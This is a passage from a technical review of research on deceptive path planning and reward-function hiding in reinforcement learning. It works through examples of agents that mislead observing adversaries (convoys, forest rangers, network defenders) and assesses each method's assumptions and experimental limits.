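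The proof requires each action to have only one possible result. If chance affects the results, the method can favour a move that is worse on average because it sometimes turns out well. Suppose that λ is 1, a risky move costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a safe move always costs 4. The risky move costs 5 on average, so the best policy should favour the safe move by a factor of e, or about 2.7. But half the simulations of the risky move cost 0 and get a weight of 1, while every simulation of the safe move gets a weight of e^−4 ≈ 0.02, so the agent would favour the risky move by a factor of about 27.

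The method therefore suits a vehicle with reliable steering but not a drone in a strong crosswind. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) restates the method and explicitly keeps the same condition.

The main advantage of learning by trial and error is that it can handle continuous positions, speeds and angles. In Patil and colleagues' one example, a wheeled vehicle has to reach a target area within 50 steps and has a hidden goal of avoiding zones under fire. An obedient agent avoids those zones on only 4 per cent of journeys. The deceptive agent avoids them more often. Lowering λ makes it avoid them more often still, but also makes its behaviour easier to distinguish from an obedient agent's.

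The agent used 100,000 simulations at every step. If each ran to the end of the journey, the total would be about 128 million simulated moves, although computers can run them in parallel. Patil and colleagues leave open how many simulations the method needs. The number probably depends on how often obedient journeys also achieve the agent's goal. If 4 per cent do, 100,000 simulations include about 4,000 successes. If only one obedient journey in ten million avoided the fire, most batches would include no successes, and the agent would have nothing useful to copy.

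Patil and colleagues' agent knows the policy that the supervisor expects, so it doesn't have to predict anybody's beliefs from the environment. A convoy that hides its destination would first have to work out how the observer expects an honest convoy to travel to each of the five destinations, which again takes a map or a great deal of practice.

### Other ways to learn

Some researchers hide a reward function by adding random noise to the Q-values or policy updates while the agent learns. Liu and colleagues point out that this solves a different problem, because it assumes a single reward function that the observer can't see, rather than a list of candidates that she knows. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) argues that noise is also a poor way to hide the reward function, since more noise makes the agent's rewards vary widely, and reports that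 deception protects it better.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* is a more direct successor. Its agent begins by imitating routes from the ambiguity model, then keeps learning over 400 journeys. After each journey, the agent receives the probability that the observer gave to each goal, and its reward is higher when the real goal's probability was low. The agent therefore doesn't have to calculate these probabilities from travel costs or Q-values, but it needs access to them. The observer in these experiments is a neural network that learns from every journey, and both the ambiguity model and DEAM deceived it less and less over successive journeys.

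## What must still be assumed about the observer?

DEAM learns without a transition model, but it still uses a fixed formula to compute the observer's beliefs from its Q-values. The formula assumes a naive observer who knows the candidate goals, only watches, and reasons the same way on every journey. These assumptions come partly from goal recognition. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* points out that classical goal recognition methods assume nearly optimal behaviour and usually treat each journey separately. Training in the environment can't correct a wrong assumption about the observer unless she takes part in the training.

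### An observer who suspects a trick

On the 7 by 7 grid, a naive observer who sees the agent at (4,3) gives the real goal a probability of 0.12 and the decoy 0.88. Suppose instead that she thinks the agent is a deceiver with probability q, and that a deceiver moves like an honest agent with the other goal. Her belief in the real goal is then:

(1 − q) × 0.12 + q × 0.88

This gives 0.27 when q is 0.2. When q is 0.5 it gives 0.5, so the feint tells her nothing. When q is 0.8 it gives 0.73, so the feint makes the real goal look more likely. The middle column keeps her at 0.5 whatever q is, because it suits both goals equally well. Ambiguity is therefore safer than exaggeration against a suspicious observer, at least with two goals. With five, an observer who recognizes an exaggeration must still choose among the other four goals.

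Real people may not reason like this. Warning participants made no consistent difference in Chen and colleagues' study, although Dragan and colleagues found that people recognized a robot's deception when the robot repeated it.

Game theory can remove the assumption that the observer is naive. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* cites games in which misleading moves are part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The observer in these games knows that the agent may deceive her, but the agent still benefits from deception. Because these equilibria remain difficult to compute, the paper keeps the naive observer and instead drops the assumption that she can't interfere.

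### When the observer can block the road

Suppose the convoy is going to the airport, and the hospital is its only decoy. The observer can close one of two bridges. The table shows how many minutes each journey would take.

| | To the airport | To the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both bridges open | 20 | 20 |
| North bridge closed | 40 | 20 |
| South bridge closed | 20 | 30 |

If she assigns probability p to the airport, she expects a journey of 20 + 20p minutes if she closes the north bridge and 30 − 10p if she closes the south bridge. She closes the north bridge when p is above a third. An ambiguous planner that held her at 0.5 would fail, because she would close the north bridge and double the convoy's journey time. Getting p just below a third is enough to keep the north bridge open, and lowering it further gains nothing.

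In decision theory, the value of information is what a decision-maker gains by knowing something before she chooses. The value-of-information method applies this idea through two measures:

- **Observer value of belief** is the longest journey she expects to be able to cause, given her beliefs. In the example, it is lowest at p = 1/3, where it is about 26.7 minutes. Minimising it corresponds to ambiguity, although the best belief is no longer an even split.
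- **Agent value of belief** is the journey the agent would really face after the intervention she would choose. It is 40 minutes when p is above a third and 20 when it is below. Minimising it corresponds to exaggeration.

In Lewis and Miller's pirate example, a false belief slowed the pirate down only if it sent him the wrong way, which shows why such measures are useful.

To calculate the measures, the planner first runs soft value iteration for every goal on every altered map, which gives the journey costs in the table. It predicts the observer's belief at each place with Savas and colleagues' formula and works out which intervention she would choose there. Each place then has a cost, and the planner puts these costs into the same two linear programs that Savas and colleagues use. (As printed, the formula sets the journey cost equal to the soft value, which has the opposite sign. A program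 that followed it literally would have the observer choose the least harmful intervention.)

Journey costs are measured from the starting point, not from the agent's position when the observer acts. Closing a bridge that the convoy has already crossed therefore looks as useful to the modelled observer as closing it at the start. This keeps the calculation simple, because the cost of reaching each place is fixed in advance, but makes the predicted intervention less reliable late in a journey.

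Savas and colleagues' parameter γ_a still controls the length of detours. In the bridge example, every place on a route adds at least 20 to the total cost, however well the deception works. When γ_a is 1, the total therefore grows quickly with the route's length, and the planner stays close to a shortest path. Lowering γ_a allows longer deceptive detours.

The experiments used two grids on which the observer could place one obstacle at one of several marked points. On the first, Savas and colleagues' exaggeration policy took a shortest path at every setting, and their ambiguity policy did so at all but one. The new planner feinted towards the right-hand point, where an obstacle would not block its shortest path. On the second grid, the observer could affect the routes to only two of the goals. The older policies made detours to mislead her about the other goals, but these had no benefit.

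The comparison also included a conservative planner, which treats the problem as a game and plans for the worst possible intervention. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of possible interventions, while the new planner's grows linearly. Ten possible interventions would multiply the conservative planner's computation by up to about a thousand.

The results depended on when the observer intervened. Each grid has a critical deception window, a period when the observer's beliefs depend strongly on where the agent is and an intervention can still set the agent back a lot. On the first grid, the window covers steps 1 to 5. When the observer intervened in this window, the value-of-information policies produced shorter journeys than the older policies and matched or beat the conservative planner. On the second grid, the window covers steps 19 to 30. The value-of-information policies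 beat the older exaggeration policy throughout this window, but the older ambiguity policy did better than them after step 26. Outside the windows, the older policies did better on the first grid, and results were mixed on the second.

These figures average ten values of γ_a, so they don't show how well-tuned versions of each method would compare. The simulated observer also chose her interventions with the formula the planner used to predict them. The experiments support the claim that a planner should consider how the observer will act on her beliefs, but they provide little evidence about an observer who reasons differently.

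The method also again requires a fully known MDP, and it needs more information about the environment than the passive version did because each possible intervention creates another map. If an obstacle blocks a cell that the wind could blow a drone into, someone has to specify where the drone ends up instead. A learner like DEAM could in principle avoid the need to specify these transitions, but with five goals and three interventions it would need subagents for 15 more combinations of goal and map.

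### Hiding a whole reward function

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't need a list of candidate goals, because she infers a whole reward function from recorded behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but an observer who infers a good one learns far more than a destination. A poacher who watches forest rangers, for example, could learn how much they value every valley they patrol.

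Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, show that random behaviour is a poor defence against such an observer. They examine an existing method that makes an agent's choices as random as possible while still earning a minimum reward. Suppose three valleys are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the rangers, who visit one each day and must average at least 2.4. The method sends them to these valleys on about 55, 29 and 15 per cent of days respectively.

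Each probability is proportional to e raised to a constant times the valley's value. The standard IRL method assumes this behaviour, so a poacher can take logarithms of the visit frequencies and recover the order of the valleys and the relative gaps between their values. Chirra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any MDP with a finite number of states and actions. An observer who knows how often the agent takes each action recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one, however much randomness the designer has added.

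More randomness slows the poacher down. If the rangers accept an average of 2.07, they visit the valleys on about 37, 33 and 30 per cent of days. She would then need roughly 2,300 days to tell the best valley from the second best with reasonable confidence, compared with about 45 days before. But rangers who picked valleys blindly would average 2, so the rangers would have to give up nearly all the gain from planning to get this delay.

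Chirra and colleagues' alternative, Max Misinformation, gives the agent a false reward, called an anti-reward, for behaviour that scores poorly on its real reward. The agent maximises its anti-reward while still earning the minimum real reward. If the rangers receive anti-reward only for visiting the worst valley, they go there on 30 per cent of days, to the best valley on the other 70 per cent, and never to the middle one. Their real reward still averages 2.4. The poacher would wrongly rank the worst valley above the middle one but would still identify the best.

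The choice of anti-reward matters a great deal. If it were given for visits to the middle valley instead, the rangers would go there on 60 per cent of days and to the best valley on 40 per cent. They would still average 2.4, but the poacher would now pick the wrong valley as the best. As in path planning, a good decoy can be visited with little loss.

With a known transition model, Max Misinformation is a linear program. Chirra and colleagues consider a known model unrealistic in many settings, so they also give a version that learns without one. It trains the agent on the anti-reward plus a weighted real reward, and adjusts the weight until the agent earns the required minimum. They also tested the method against two IRL algorithms modified for an observer who knows she is being deceived, and report that it remained effective. Few other studies in this literature test a suspicious observer.

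Kim and colleagues work with a known model and make the trade-off between reward and deception explicit. Their linear program maximises the real reward over occupancy measures, and a deception weight β controls an extra term:

- **Diversionary deception** adds β times the squared difference from the honest occupancy measure, so the agent behaves as differently as it can afford to.
- **Targeted deception** subtracts β times the squared difference from a false occupancy measure that the designer has chosen.
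- **Equivocal deception** subtracts β times the squared difference between the visits to the real goal states and the visits to the decoy ones.

The targeted and equivocal versions are convex problems, so a solver can find the best solution overall. The diversionary version rewards distance from a point, which can create many local optima.

The largest possible loss of reward provably grows in proportion to β, so a designer can choose β according to the loss she is willing to accept. The actual loss can be much smaller. In one diversionary example with β at 0.4, the guaranteed minimum was about 67 per cent of the honest reward, but the policy kept 99 per cent.

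Their test uses a network of five machines, some real and some decoys. Each machine can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and the defender can defend it, reset it or wait. An adversary watches 500 runs of 500 steps, uses IRL to estimate the rewards, and attacks the machine that seems most important. Without deception, the strongest of the three IRL algorithms, a neural network method, found a real machine in at least 99 of 100 trials.

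Targeted deception worked best. With β at 0.02, the adversary attacked a chosen decoy in all 100 trials, and the policy kept at least 99.9 per cent of the reward. Equivocal deception was less consistent. With one real machine and one chosen decoy, the adversary attacked the real one in 19 to 58 trials, depending on β. Diversionary deception makes the policy behave differently but doesn't control which mistake the adversary makes. With one real machine, it cut the adversary's successes to zero at β = 0.4, but they rose to 42 at β = 0.9, about twice what random guessing among five machines would give.

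The high rewards probably depend on this setting. A decoy machine's rewards are 1 per cent of a real machine's, so the defender can make it behave in almost any way while losing almost no reward. A convoy has no spare vehicles to use as decoys, so it bears the full loss from every detour.

Kim and colleagues assume that the adversary sees every state and action, and they leave an adversary who expects deception to future work. Their programs use the transition probabilities in every constraint on the flow between states. Because the programs plan for all five machines jointly, they have 12^5 = 248,832 combinations of state and action, and ten machines would give about 62 billion.

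### Repeated journeys

Masters and Sardina's observer would make the same mistake every day. Suppose the convoy drives up the middle column each morning and always turns left at the top. After ten journeys, an observer who started out undecided and simply counted the turns would give the left-hand goal a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, without comparing any travel costs.

Some strategies still work when repeated, provided the destination changes at random from day to day. If the convoy uses the middle column for both goals, the observer learns nothing from the first six steps, however often she sees them. A convoy that always visits the decoy first does worse, because she soon learns that a convoy driving right will finish on the left.

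*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* assumes an observer that reads the agent's positions in order and first trains on honest shortest paths. On each journey, the observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route before predicting which of five goals is the real one. It then learns the full route and the real goal, and updates itself once. The grids have 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells, and the results are averaged over 100 runs of 400 journeys.

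The ambiguity model did well at first because the observer had seen only honest agents, but it kept to a largely fixed route that she learned to recognise. By the last journey, she could identify the goals of both the ambiguity model and DEAM early in their routes. The study plots this decline but gives no final probabilities in the text, so the size of the decline is less clear than its direction.

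The agent can learn too, with the observer's probabilities as feedback after every journey. An agent that did only this still got worse, because each adjustment counters the observer as she was on the last journey, and she has changed by the next one.

Deceptive meta planning (DeMP) adds a slower level of learning. The agent starts with a saved set of neural network weights, makes two journeys and adjusts the weights after each one, with a penalty that pushes the observer's probabilities towards an even split. DeMP then changes the saved weights, aiming for a starting point from which the next two adjustments will work better. The learning rate for the saved weights is a tenth of the rate for ordinary adjustments.

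DeMP kept the observer's belief in the real goal lower than any other agent throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. Its routes also became more varied, so the observer had no single pattern to learn. When DeMP updated the saved weights after every journey instead of every two, it did about as badly as the agent with one level of learning. Very long gaps between updates also made it slightly worse.

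In the pirate test, the agents faced observers who had already watched 50, 200 or 400 journeys, with 100 trials for each setting. The pirate caught every kind of agent, including DeMP, more often as the observer gained experience, but DeMP's capture rate rose most slowly. DeMP therefore delays the observer's learning without stopping it.

The theory behind DeMP doesn't fully explain this success. In the proof, the update to the saved weights contains a term for how the agent's route will change the observer's next update, which lets the agent anticipate her. Calculating that term requires knowing how she learns, but the agent receives only her probabilities. To save computing time, the version in the experiments also leaves out second-order terms, the kind the proof depends on. DeMP's advantage may come from the greater variety of its routes rather than from anticipating the observer.

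The description of the tests is also unclear about whether the real goal changes. According to one passage, it is drawn at random for each journey, but another suggests that the start and goal stay fixed for the whole run. If the goal never changed, an observer could identify it under any planner by remembering where the last journey ended, and DeMP's results would mainly reflect how slowly this neural network learns.

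DeMP doesn't use the transition model during its 400 journeys, but it first imitates about 10,000 ambiguity-model routes, and generating those requires Q-functions for every goal. It also needs the observer's probabilities after each trip, which the assassin's controller wouldn't send to the convoy. At best, the convoy might notice whether anyone had been waiting at its destination.

### Being hard to predict

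A designer can also ignore the observer's beliefs about goals and instead make the agent's next action hard to predict. In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) borrow the surrogate from research on explaining neural networks, where a small, simple model imitates a complicated policy so that people can understand it. They train a surrogate on the agent's behaviour after every practice episode, then lower the agent's reward if the surrogate predicts the agent's actions well.

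Their surrogates are decision trees, which predict an action by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions about the situation. A tree learns from part of the episode, and its accuracy A is the share of correct predictions on a separate part. The agent's final reward is:

[(1 − λ) × task result + λ × (1 − 2A)] × (time limit − time taken)

The task result is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and λ sets the importance of being unpredictable. For a successful agent, the part in square brackets simplifies to 1 − 2λA. When λ is 0.8, this is negative if the tree predicts more than 62.5 per cent of the actions correctly. An agent that runs out of time scores zero, because the part in brackets is multiplied by the time left. A successful but predictable agent can therefore score worse than one that runs out of time, which helps to explain why very high values of λ produced erratic agents. When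 λ is 0.5 or less, a successful agent never scores below zero.

The method was tested in two games. In one, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while an opponent who doesn't know the goal drops obstacles, at first randomly and later in the directions the agent has favoured. In the other, a minnow tries to cross an arena past a shark. Values of λ around 0.8 in the first game and 0.5 in the second gave the best balance between winning and being hard to predict. An ordinary minnow with enough noise added to make its choices equally random was still easier to predict than the trained minnow, so the trained minnow's behaviour was more organised than random variation.

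Being hard to predict is different from hiding a goal. On the 7 by 7 grid, an agent could take its six steps up and three steps left in random order. An observer would often guess its next step wrong, but after the first step left she would give the top left corner a probability of 0.88. If the agent instead goes up the middle column, every step before the turn is easy to predict, but none of them reveals the goal.

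The method needs an environment to practise in, but no transition model or assumption about how the opponent infers goals. It does assume that the opponent is about as capable as the surrogate. A decision tree of depth three, as in the grid game, can give at most eight different answers, so a larger model might easily predict behaviour that defeats the tree. The surrogate also has to learn from one episode at a time, while an opponent could collect hundreds.

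The opponents in the games follow fixed rules. The shark always swims straight at the minnow's current position without trying to predict its next move, so the minnow's wins don't show that unpredictability protected it. Shymanski and colleagues expect their agents to hold up better against opponents that learn during play, but they haven't tested this.
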